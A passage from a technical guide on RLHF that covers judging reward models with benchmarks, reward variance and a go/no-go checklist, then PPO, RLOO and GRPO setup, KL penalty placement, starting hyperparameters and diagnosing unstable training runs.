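Public benchmarks are the quickest way to compare reward models. Running RewardBench 2 on a model with 8 billion parameters takes about eight minutes. Its 1,865 prompts cover facts, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several equally good answers. Except in the last category, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

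In the PPO experiment with 17 reward models mentioned earlier, every run started from the same Tülu 3 SFT model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained with DPO on the same preference data as many of the reward models averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight from the Tülu 3 lineage, trained on similar prompts | 55.5 to 68.5 | 51.2 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
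| A ninth of the same kind | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Three from the same lineage with poor scores | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two from the same lineage, trained only on other prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Among the first eight, benchmark scores spanned 13 points, but scores after PPO spanned only 1.2. The best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score of the eight. The correlation within this group is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The benchmark did identify the three poor models, so it is useful for ruling models out but not for choosing between good ones.

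The last row is more surprising because the Llama-based reward models had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-16 selection, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. Both lineages start from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. A lower KL penalty didn't close the gap, and other benchmarks didn't predict it either. The experiment doesn't explain the effect and covers only three such reward models and one policy. Still, RewardBench 2 sensibly recommends that teams apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own SFT model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

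Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found a similarly weak link between reward model accuracy and policy improvement with different models. They trained four policies against each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with ArmoRM. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

They argue that some errors have little effect on training. Reinforcement learning mainly raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average. Suppose the policy's replies to the presentation prompt average 0.8, and the reward model wrongly gives a useless reply 0.5 and a mediocre one 0.3. Training makes both less likely, so their order hardly matters. The error would matter much more if the useless reply scored 1.5. An error can even help training. In one simulation, a policy settled on a common response worth 0.8 and took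 a long time to find a rarer one worth 1.0. When the researchers scored the common response at −1 instead, the policy moved straight to the better one.

Shang and colleagues therefore propose a version of accuracy that ignores a ranking error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average for that prompt. This version usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, though its correlations also stayed below 0.4. It is easy to calculate because the best-of-n samples can be used to estimate the policy's average.

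For generative reward models, the soundness of the reasons behind verdicts may predict the trained policy's performance better than the accuracy of the verdicts. Lai and colleagues found that two judges with similar accuracy had opposite effects on the policy. They also compared several judges on three benchmarks, where the correlation between label accuracy and the trained policy's average score was between 0.22 and 0.38. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when they counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also sound.

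These high figures should be treated with caution because they come from a handful of judges and one policy, and two of the judges were trained with a reward for sound reasons. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them, so its own rate of unsound reasons (5.6% of correct verdicts on HelpSteer3) is also hard to interpret. Reading the reasons for about 100 correct verdicts, as suggested earlier, is still a quick check. A scalar model gives no reasons, so controlled edits are needed to test whether its correct verdicts are soundly based.

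A general benchmark can also miss the preferences that matter for a product. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which both responses are good but only one meets a particular user's needs. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, reached 75.94% accuracy in its strongest category. In the main test, the models were given no information about the user, so a perfect score wasn't realistic. People also rated the chosen responses somewhat higher on general quality, which may explain part of the accuracy above 50%.

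Ma and colleagues describe their benchmark as a strong predictor of results after training, but their evidence is thin. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the trained policy's performance was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. The two benchmarks they compared it with did worse, at 0.03 to 0.14. All these figures come from six reward models and a policy with only half a billion parameters. With six models, a rank correlation must reach almost 0.9 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The more useful lesson is that a product team should write its own test pairs for the preferences its users care about.

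### Reward variance

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a poor guide for training. Suppose the policy writes four replies to the presentation prompt. One reward model scores them 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and another scores them 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. Both have perfect accuracy, but the second gives the policy a much weaker signal to favour the best reply.

Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's responses to one prompt:

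$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

In the example, the variance is 1.25 for the first model and 0.0125 for the second. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. A variance 100 times smaller therefore makes this minimum about 4.6 times longer, other things being equal.

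Multiplying the second model's scores by ten would remove the difference, so variances are comparable only when the reward models' scores are on a common scale. Low variance on that scale means a reward model separates other responses well but not the ones this policy writes. For example, it may give gibberish −5 and every fluent reply about 1, so a policy that always writes fluent replies learns almost nothing from it. The same reward model could work well for a weaker policy that sometimes writes gibberish, so the team has to measure reward variance on the policy it will train.

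The experiment with five reward models described earlier also included a sixth. It had ArmoRM's exact ranking but deliberately compressed scores:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on the policy's responses for half the prompts | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on none of the policy's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
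| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

The reward model with perfect ranking improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the prompts, real improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was weak or negative, partly because the researchers had built the perfectly accurate model to have low variance.

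High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest improvement in real quality. In longer runs with an imperfect reward model, real quality also levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

The best-of-16 samples are enough to check reward variance. For each prompt, the team calculates the standard deviation of the 16 scores and divides it by the standard deviation of the reward model's scores on a varied set of responses. This set should be the same for every candidate reward model. If the ratio is close to zero on many prompts, the team should read some of those samples. If the responses are equally good, the policy can learn little from those prompts. If people can easily tell which responses are better, the reward model needs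 more training pairs like them.

### A go or no-go checklist

No published standard sets pass marks for these tests, so the thresholds below are only starting points. If a model fails and the team retrains it, they should run every test again on the new version, with test pairs that were not used to choose the fix.

| Check | Go | No-go |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by slice | Clearly above 50% on every important slice, including the current policy's responses | An important slice is no better than guessing: collect more pairs for it |
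| Noisy-label ceiling | Overall accuracy is below the ceiling and within about 15 points of it | Accuracy is far above the ceiling: look for test pairs in the training data |
| Calibration | Accuracy rises with the score gap on each main type of prompt | The widest gaps are less reliable than moderate ones: look for a shortcut |
| Edits to style | The model favours each edited version about as often as people do, within 10 points | The model favours flattery or padding much more often: add pairs that reject it |
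| Edits to facts | The correct version wins at least 90% of the time | False versions often win: add factual pairs or a separate check |
| Best-of-16 | People prefer the selected response, and the margin of error excludes 50% | The win rate is near 50%, or falls as *n* grows: don't start training |
| Match with the policy | The reward model comes from the policy's lineage and trained on similar prompts | Either differs: retrain from the team's SFT model |
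| Reward variance | Scores differ clearly wherever people see a difference | Most prompts get nearly identical scores: add pairs from the current policy |
| Reasons, for a generative model | Most correct verdicts rest on relevant reasons | Many rest on length or formatting: train on the reasons too |

If two reward models pass every check, a short PPO run with each is a more direct comparison than their benchmark scores, which are a poor way to choose between them. People or an independent model then judge the outputs of the two trained policies.

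## Setting up the policy optimisation

PPO, RLOO and GRPO all make a token more likely when the reward is higher than expected and less likely when it is lower. They differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward. PPO trains a separate model for this, so it has the most parts to set up, and even a short run needs most of them.

### One PPO step

PPO uses the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model, which predicts the remaining reward from each token onward. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 4* that if each model has 7 billion parameters, the weights of all four take about 56 GB in 16-bit precision. Gradients and optimiser state need additional memory.

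A step starts with a batch of prompts, and the policy writes a response to each. The training code runs the responses through all four models and stores the results. During the weight updates that follow, it recomputes only what the updates change:

| Quantity | When the code computes it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, and a mask that marks which belong to the response | At sampling | Everything |
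| Log-probabilities under the policy that wrote the response | At sampling | Measuring how far each update moves the policy |
| Log-probabilities under the reference model | At sampling | The KL penalty |
| The reward model's score | At sampling | The reward |
| The value model's predictions | At sampling | The advantages |
| Log-probabilities under the current policy | At every update | The policy's loss |
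| The value model's current predictions | At every update | The value model's loss |

The score arrives once, at the end of the response, while the KL penalty applies at every token. Write $k_t$ for the log ratio of token *t*, meaning the logarithm of its probability under the policy minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. If *T* is the last token, the reward for token *t* is

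$$r_t = -\beta k_t + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the warm reply to the presentation prompt scores 2.0, β is 0.05, and the log ratios of its tokens add up to 8 nats. The penalty is 0.4, so the total reward is 1.6.

A single token's log ratio can be negative, although a KL divergence can't. In their 2023 reproduction of OpenAI's code, Huang and colleagues give an example in which the log ratios of three tokens after one update are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. The first two tokens have become less likely than under the reference model, so the KL penalty slightly raises their reward. The example leaves out the minus sign in front of β, and code copied from it would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model.

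The value model's predictions then turn rewards into advantages, usually by generalised advantage estimation (GAE). With $V_t$ as the prediction just before token *t*,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

Here δ measures how much better things look after the token than before it. The discount γ is normally 1 in RLHF, so a reward at the end of the response counts in full at the beginning. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the warm reply has only three tokens, and λ is 0.95:

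| Token | Log ratio | Reward | Predicted value | δ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 3 (EOS) | 4 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

With λ at 1, the first token's advantage would be 0.6, which is the total reward of 1.6 minus the predicted 1.0. This estimate is noisy because it uses the rewards actually received. With λ at 0, the advantage would be 0.2, which is less noisy but depends heavily on the value model being right. Setting λ to 0.95 gives an estimate close to the one at λ = 1.

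The policy's loss uses the ratio ρ between each token's current probability, $p_t$, and its stored one, $p_t^{\text{old}}$. It also uses a clipped copy of the ratio, *c*, which can't go below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε:

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{old}}}, \qquad c_t = \max\big(1-\varepsilon,\; \min(\rho_t,\; 1+\varepsilon)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min(\rho_t A_t,\; c_t A_t)\big]$$

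With ε at 0.2, the loss falls as the second token's probability rises, until that probability is 20% above its stored value and the gradient for this token becomes zero. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient becomes zero once the probability is 20% below its stored value. Clipping doesn't block corrections, so if earlier updates have made such a token 30% more likely, the gradient still lowers its probability. Clipping restrains each step by comparing the policy with the version that generated the batch, while the KL penalty restrains the whole run by comparing the policy with the SFT model.

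The value model trains alongside the policy. Its target at each token is the stored prediction plus the advantage, which gives 1.57, 1.69 and 1.80 in the example. Many implementations also clip the change in its predictions within a step.

The code usually splits the batch into minibatches and may go through the whole batch several times before discarding it. Every ratio is 1 at the first update, and clipping starts to matter only as the policy changes. Reusing the batch is attractive because generating responses is slow. In *OpenRLHF*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) took 471 seconds to process 1,024 prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model, including 263 seconds to generate responses and 171 to train. Lambert warns that after about six passes the stored responses differ too much from what the policy would now write.

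### RLOO and GRPO

RLOO and GRPO have no value model, so they also need no GAE and no value loss. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and these show what reward to expect. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average reward of the *other* responses. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the average of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

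$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

For four replies to the presentation prompt, the results are:

| Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| 0.4 | −0.80 | −1.34 |

The first reply's rivals average 0.8, so its RLOO advantage is 0.8. The group's mean is 1.0 and its standard deviation 0.447, so its GRPO advantage is 0.6 / 0.447. (PyTorch's standard deviation function divides by *K* − 1 by default, and code that relies on it gives 1.16.)

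Suppose instead that the four rewards are 1.03, 1.01, 0.99 and 0.97. The RLOO advantages shrink by a factor of 20, to between −0.04 and 0.04, while the GRPO advantages stay the same. This rarely causes trouble when a checking program returns 0 or 1, because the scores in a group are either really different or identical. A learned reward model almost never gives exact ties, so GRPO makes a full-sized update even when the differences are mostly reward model error, which is a good reason to prefer RLOO for RLHF.

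The case for GRPO is that the same score gap may mean different things on different prompts. Kutalev and Markoff point out in *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) that a gap of 1 on one prompt could matter as much as a gap of 1,000 on another. RLOO and GRPO both cancel differences in the overall level of the scores, but only GRPO cancels differences in scale. The calibration plots described earlier can help decide between them. If a given gap predicts people's choices about equally well on every type of prompt, its size carries information that RLOO keeps and GRPO discards.

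PPO can give each token its own advantage, while RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same one. If a long reply has one bad sentence, only PPO can give that sentence's tokens a lower advantage than the rest. But the response is scored only once, at the end, so these per-token advantages are only as accurate as the value model. PPO also works with one response per prompt, which lets a batch cover more prompts.

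RLOO is the easiest method to get right on a first run. In its basic form it has no clipping and suits a single update per batch. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped loss and can reuse responses for further updates. These arguments are based on how the methods work, so a team with enough compute should run two of the methods against the same reward model. Lambert also describes two newer variants that change the clipping. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its tokens' ratios. CISPO uses the clipped ratio as a fixed weight, so tokens past the limit still contribute to the gradient.

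### Where to put the KL penalty

PPO implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO usually adds it to the loss. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that the result depends on both this choice and how the code estimates the KL divergence.

Computing the exact divergence would require summing over every possible response, so training code estimates it from the tokens the policy happened to write. The simple estimator, K1, is the log ratio used above. The other common one, K3, is $q - 1 - \log q$, where *q* is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Suppose only two tokens are possible. The policy gives each 50%, and the reference model gives them 25% and 75%:

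| Token | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| B | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| Average over the policy's samples | 0.144 | 0.144 |

Both estimators equal the true divergence on average. K3 varies less and is never negative, which explains its popularity. But training uses the gradient, which can be wrong even when the average is correct.

When the penalty is part of the reward, its value is just a number that scales the push on the sampled tokens. With K1 this gives the gradient of the true KL divergence on average. When the penalty is part of the loss, the software differentiates the estimate itself and treats the sampled tokens as given. The reference model's part of K1 is constant, which leaves the gradient of log π. Averaged over the policy's own samples, that is

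$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Putting K1 in the loss therefore adds noise without, on average, pulling the policy towards the reference model. Putting K3 in the loss does pull it towards the reference model, but with the gradient of a different divergence from the one in the RLHF objective.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with RLOO, at β values from 0.05 to 1:

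| Estimator | Place | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Biased (averages to zero) | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 but not at 1, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of its stability at 0.1. Of the two stable options, K1 in the reward produced better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on science subjects it hadn't trained on. Llama's scores were 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on science.

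The proof that K1 in the reward is unbiased assumes that the current policy generated the responses, which stops being true after the first minibatch. Training still stayed stable when Shah and colleagues split each batch of 1,024 into minibatches of 256. They also trained asynchronously on responses from policies 5 to 20 steps out of date. In these runs, both stable options kept training steady, while training with no penalty became unstable.

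All these experiments used checkable answers. The algebra holds for any reward, but the size of the benefit might not carry over to RLHF, and the preference for a small β certainly shouldn't. Lower values did better in these tests, and the best run on a code task had no penalty, but a checking program, unlike a learned reward model, doesn't become less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference model.

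PPO and RLOO should therefore use the K1 estimator in the reward. In the veRL library, this means setting `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"`. In OpenRLHF, it means choosing the `k1` estimator and leaving `use_kl_loss` unset. The choice is less clear for GRPO. Lambert notes that putting the penalty in the loss keeps it out of the advantage calculation, where GRPO would otherwise divide it by each group's standard deviation, making β effectively larger on some prompts than on others. A team that puts the penalty in the loss for this reason should use K3.

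### How strong the penalty should be

Published papers disagree about whether the KL penalty, weighted by β, is necessary. Zheng and colleagues found it critical. With β at 0.05, their 7-billion-parameter policy trained stably for much longer than it did when they only normalised or clipped the rewards. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a β of 0.001, which Anthropic thought "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

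The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Anthropic's KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so its penalty was below 0.1, too little to affect a policy whose score is rising by whole points. Anthropic's remark is also a judgement, since it reported no comparison with a run without the penalty. The remark is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a coefficient 50 times larger.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI varied β and collected human ratings of the resulting models. Values of 0 and 2 both did poorly, and values of about 0.01 to 0.02 did best. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that a β of 0.5 could make training collapse.

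*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, in experiments where a larger reward model stood in for people. Quality depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the value of β. This could also explain part of Zheng and colleagues' result, because a policy that moves more slowly takes longer to reach the point where it breaks down. The finding may be sensitive to other settings, according to the paper.

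A value of β can't safely be reused across projects, because its effect depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. At a KL divergence of 20 nats, the penalty is 0.02 with a β of 0.001, 0.3 with 0.015, 1.0 with 0.05 and 10 with 0.5. A team can compare these penalties with the gap between the scores its own reward model gives to a typical response and a very good one. If that gap is about 2, a β of 0.05 restrains the policy substantially and 0.5 leaves it almost no room to improve.

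Another option is to choose a target divergence and let the code adjust β. OpenAI's 2019 code, as Huang and colleagues describe it, started β at 0.15 with a target of 6 nats. After each batch, it raised β if the divergence was above the target and lowered it if the divergence was below. With 512 responses per batch, β changes by at most about 1% after each batch, which is too slow to control a run whose policy is diverging quickly.

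### Making the probabilities match

PPO compares a token's probability under the current policy with its probability when the text was sampled, so anything besides policy updates that changes these probabilities makes the comparison unreliable. Dropout is the usual cause, because it makes the same policy give the same token a different probability on each pass. As a result, the ratios aren't 1 at the first update, as they should be, and the KL penalty contains random noise. Huang and colleagues turn dropout off for this reason.

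Temperature can cause the same problem. If the policy samples at 0.7, the code must also divide the model's raw outputs by 0.7 before calculating log-probabilities. When Huang and colleagues left out this step in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and the model performed worse.

Computing every token's ratio before the first weight update catches both errors. Each ratio should be 1, apart from rounding. The KL penalty should also be zero, because the policy and the reference model are still identical at this point.

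### Starting the value model

The standard choice is to copy the reward model's weights into the value model. Huang and colleagues do this, citing earlier work in which it improved the first policy updates and reduced drift. But the reward model's outputs before the EOS token are unreliable. In the earlier summary, for example, the output was −4.63 at "leave", but the final score was 0.65. A value model that starts from those weights predicts a very low reward partway through, so an ordinary final reward is much higher than it predicted.

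Zheng and colleagues compared initialising the value model from the reward model with initialising it from the SFT model and a new head. The two runs differed early on but ended with similar results. Training the value model alone before updating the policy made more difference, and they recommend it in place of a learning-rate warm-up. Hu and colleagues do something similar by freezing the policy at the beginning. This step takes little extra compute. The SFT model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the value model trains on the results until its loss levels off.

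### Responses without an EOS token

If a response reaches the length limit before the EOS token, it has no position where the reward model was properly trained to give a score. Huang and colleagues let the policy write up to 53 tokens and cut the text at the first EOS token. If there isn't one, they apply the fixed score of −1 mentioned earlier, which also discourages rambling.

That score may not be low enough to act as a penalty. Huang and colleagues' published samples include two complete summaries from their smallest SFT model, which their largest reward model scored at −3.4 and −4.0. A policy trained against that reward model would score higher by never finishing than by writing either of them. It is safer to score a few hundred finished SFT responses and set the penalty near the bottom of their range. The length limit also needs checking, because if it cuts off many good answers, the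 penalty trains the policy to be brief whether or not people want that.

### Whitening rewards and advantages

Whitening rescales a set of numbers by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. PPO code commonly whitens the advantages in each batch or minibatch so that updates stay a similar size as scores change. Before computing the advantages, some code also whitens the per-token rewards and then adds their original mean back.

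Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening on summaries. With whitening, the policy wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 chose them less often. Among summaries of similar length, policies trained with and without whitening did about equally well. The lower preference rate therefore seems to come from length, and GPT-3.5 may be biased towards longer summaries.

They don't explain why the summaries became shorter, but the arithmetic suggests a reason. Suppose every response has 50 tokens and a score of 2.0 on the last one, and ignore the KL penalty. The mean reward per token is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.28. After whitening, the final token's reward is 7.04, and each of the other 49 has gone from 0 to −0.10. Each extra token now adds a negative reward, which favours shorter responses. If the average score were negative, whitening would favour longer responses instead. Since the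 direction of the effect depends on the score's arbitrary zero point, it makes sense to leave reward whitening off by default.

Reports also conflict on whether to normalise the reward model's scores with running statistics. Zheng and colleagues recommend subtracting the mean of past scores, dividing by the standard deviation and clipping the result before applying the KL penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation alone made no difference in their tests. When Kutalev and Markoff normalised scores with a moving average, training often diverged suddenly. They got much better results from normalising the advantages in each batch. Their setup differed in several ways. They trained small add-on weights instead of the whole model, and their reward model did little better than chance on many kinds of task when the shorter response was the better one. Neither report isolates the cause of the conflicting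 results.

Once the score stops rising, the remaining advantages are mostly noise, and whitening scales that noise up to unit variance. Kutalev and Markoff saw gradients become chaotic at this stage while the model slowly got worse. They advise lowering the learning rate or stopping training once the score has risen substantially.

### Averaging the loss

The loss has a value for every token, and the code has to average them into one number. Suppose a batch has one response of 100 tokens and one of 400. The weight on each token depends on the method:

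| Method | Each token of the short response | Each token of the long response | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each response, then across responses | 0.0050 | 0.00125 | GRPO |
| Average over all tokens in the batch | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | DAPO, a 2025 revision of GRPO |
| Divide each response's sum by a fixed length (here 500), then average | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | Dr. GRPO, another 2025 revision |

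Lambert warns that averaging within responses can push the policy away from long answers, and averaging over all tokens can push it towards them. The direction also depends on the sign of the advantage. With the first method, a good short response gets a stronger push per token than a good long one, which favours brevity. But a bad long response also gets a weaker correction per token than a bad short one, so long, bad responses can persist. The second method removes this difference, but gives the long response 80% of the total weight. The third method keeps the same 4-to-1 balance between the two responses, and a token's weight no longer depends on the length of the other responses in the batch.

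If the policy's responses grow longer during training, the cause could be the reward model, which may already favour length, or the way the loss is averaged over tokens. Dividing the loss by a fixed length is a reasonable default because it weights all tokens equally and the divisor stays constant during the run. If response length changes sharply, repeating a short run with another averaging method will show how much the averaging contributes.

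### Starting settings

The second column below gives starting points, not recommended final values. The other columns show what published projects used or, in Lambert's case, a typical range. A dash means the project's description gives no clear figure.

| Setting | Starting point | Huang and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Lambert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
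| Value learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | – |
| Batch size | 512 | 512 | 128 | 1,024 | 256 to 1,024 |
| Minibatch size | 128 | 512 | 32 | 128 | – |
| Passes over each batch | 1 | 4 | – | 1 | 2 to 6 |
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| GAE λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | – | – | 0.95 |
| Weight of the value loss | 0.5 | 0.1 | – | – | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.1 |

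Hu and colleagues' β comes from a sample command for a 70-billion-parameter model, and their other values come from a run with a 7-billion-parameter model. For RLOO and GRPO, the rows on the value model and GAE don't apply, and the team has to choose the number of responses per prompt. Shah and colleagues used 5 with RLOO and 16 with Dr. GRPO.

The learning rate and β need the most care. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) describes a policy learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times Zheng and colleagues', with β values up to 0.17. A higher learning rate may need a higher β, so copying only one of the two values from a project is risky. Batch size and clipping also interact, and Lambert notes that changing the learning rate can't fully make up for a smaller batch. In his view, a larger batch is one of the cheapest ways to stabilise training.

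The optimiser can make the first updates larger than expected from the learning rate. Adam, the usual choice, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant, which prevents huge steps when the estimate is tiny. This constant has much less effect early in training in PyTorch's version than in the TensorFlow version OpenAI used in 2019. With the usual settings, it is about 30 times weaker at the first step. Huang and colleagues found that, early in training, PyTorch's version clipped 2.0% of tokens and TensorFlow's clipped 0.5%, with largest ratios of 1.81 and 1.23. This did little harm to the smaller GPT-2 model, but the larger GPT-2 XL had spikes in KL divergence of up to 17.5 nats. A warm-up over the first 10% of steps keeps the learning rate low while the constant is weakest. Zheng and colleagues and *Transforming and Combining Rewards* both used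 one.

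## Monitoring a run and finding the cause of instability

A training run is unstable when the optimisation itself fails. The policy may learn nothing from the start, drift until it writes gibberish, or collapse within a few steps after training well. Over-optimisation is a different problem, because the optimiser does raise the reward score. Different causes of instability can produce the same reward curve, so finding the cause takes several other measurements.

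### What to log

| Quantity | Healthy | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Rises steadily | Spikes, swings or a plateau |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Climbs gradually to between 2 and 5 | Above 10, or stuck at 0 |
| Clip fraction | 5% to 30% | 0%, or above 50% |
| Entropy | Falls slowly | Drops to 0 |
| Response length | Stable or slightly rising | Keeps rising |
| Value loss | Falls | Doesn't fall |
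| Gradient norm | Steady, with isolated spikes | Repeated or growing spikes |
| Share of truncated responses | Low and steady | Rises suddenly |

The first five rows come from Lambert, who calls the ranges illustrative and warns that they vary with the model, task and algorithm. His debugging checklist includes the value loss. For the last two rows, a team's best guide is an earlier run that worked.

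The clip fraction is the share of tokens whose ratio is outside PPO's clipping limits. It should be 0% with a single update per batch, because the policy hasn't changed since it generated the responses. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is 0.69 nats when two tokens get 50% each and 0 when one token gets 100%. The gradient norm is the overall size of the gradient.

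KL figures are comparable only if they use the same unit. Some programs add up the log ratios over a whole response, and others average them per token. A divergence of 0.02 nats per token is 1 nat over a 50-token summary and 20 nats over a 1,000-token answer. Lambert doesn't give the unit for his range, but 2 to 5 is plausible only as a sum. With a sum, a limit of 10 is much stricter for long answers than for short ones.

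Whitening makes the average advantage zero, so the policy loss starts near zero on every batch, however good the policy is. The loss is therefore mainly useful for spotting NaN, the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation, although Lambert also lists a falling policy loss as a healthy sign.

Someone should also read responses to the same dozen prompts at regular intervals. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes runs in which accuracy suddenly dropped and response length changed sharply. Shortly before that, the model's reasoning had often become visibly odd while its final verdicts could still be correct, so the problem would not have shown up on a chart of accuracy.

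### From symptom to first check

*What Broke & Why* organises its debugging advice by symptom, and the same approach works for RLHF:

| Symptom | Likely cause | First check | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and KL stay flat from the start | Misplaced rewards, or updates too small for the number format | Print one batch token by token, and compare the weights before and after an update | Correct the mask, or keep a 32-bit copy of the weights |
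| Clip fraction is 0% despite several updates | The code reuses stored probabilities as current ones | Recompute the ratios after one update | Run the current policy again at every update |
| Ratios differ from 1 before any update | Dropout, temperature, or different generation and training software | Turn dropout off, then compare the two programs' probabilities | Match the settings and precision |
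| The first steps are chaotic | Poor value model | Compare its predictions with actual returns | Train it alone first |
| Reward moves up and down without a trend | Noisy gradients | Compare gradients from two halves of a batch | Use a larger batch |
| KL jumps and the clip fraction passes 50% | Learning rate too high, or too many updates | Plot the clip fraction for each update | Lower the learning rate or make fewer passes |
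| Reward drops after a long good stretch, often with gradient spikes | Generation and training software disagree | Plot the largest gap in token probability | Match precision, then correct or filter samples |
| The loss becomes NaN | Identical rewards in a group, an empty response, or overflow | Find the first NaN value | Guard divisions, or scale the loss |
| KL spikes and broken markers appear in the text | The policy confuses its control tokens | Read raw output with the markers visible | Return to SFT on correctly formatted examples |
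| Entropy nears 0 and replies become identical | The policy has settled too early | Compare several replies to one prompt | Restart earlier with a lower learning rate or higher β |
| Truncated responses become common | The policy has stopped producing the EOS token | Count the responses that contain it | Check the padding token and the penalty for not finishing |

The row on broken markers comes from *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026). The paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model often collapsed, with sudden drops in reward and lasting spikes in KL divergence. Fragments of tool-call markers had begun to appear in ordinary replies, and eventually the model wrote little except a marker that opens a tool call and one that ends the turn. The researchers concluded that the model had mostly kept its underlying ability. SFT on tool-use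 examples before reinforcement learning kept this model stable, but a second model still collapsed occasionally.

### Silent errors in the training code

Lambert considers silent mistakes harder to find than errors in the mathematics, because training continues but the model learns the wrong thing. A common one puts the reward in the last column of a batch instead of on the response's last token. Suppose a three-token response scores 2.0 and the code pads the row to match a longer response:

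| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
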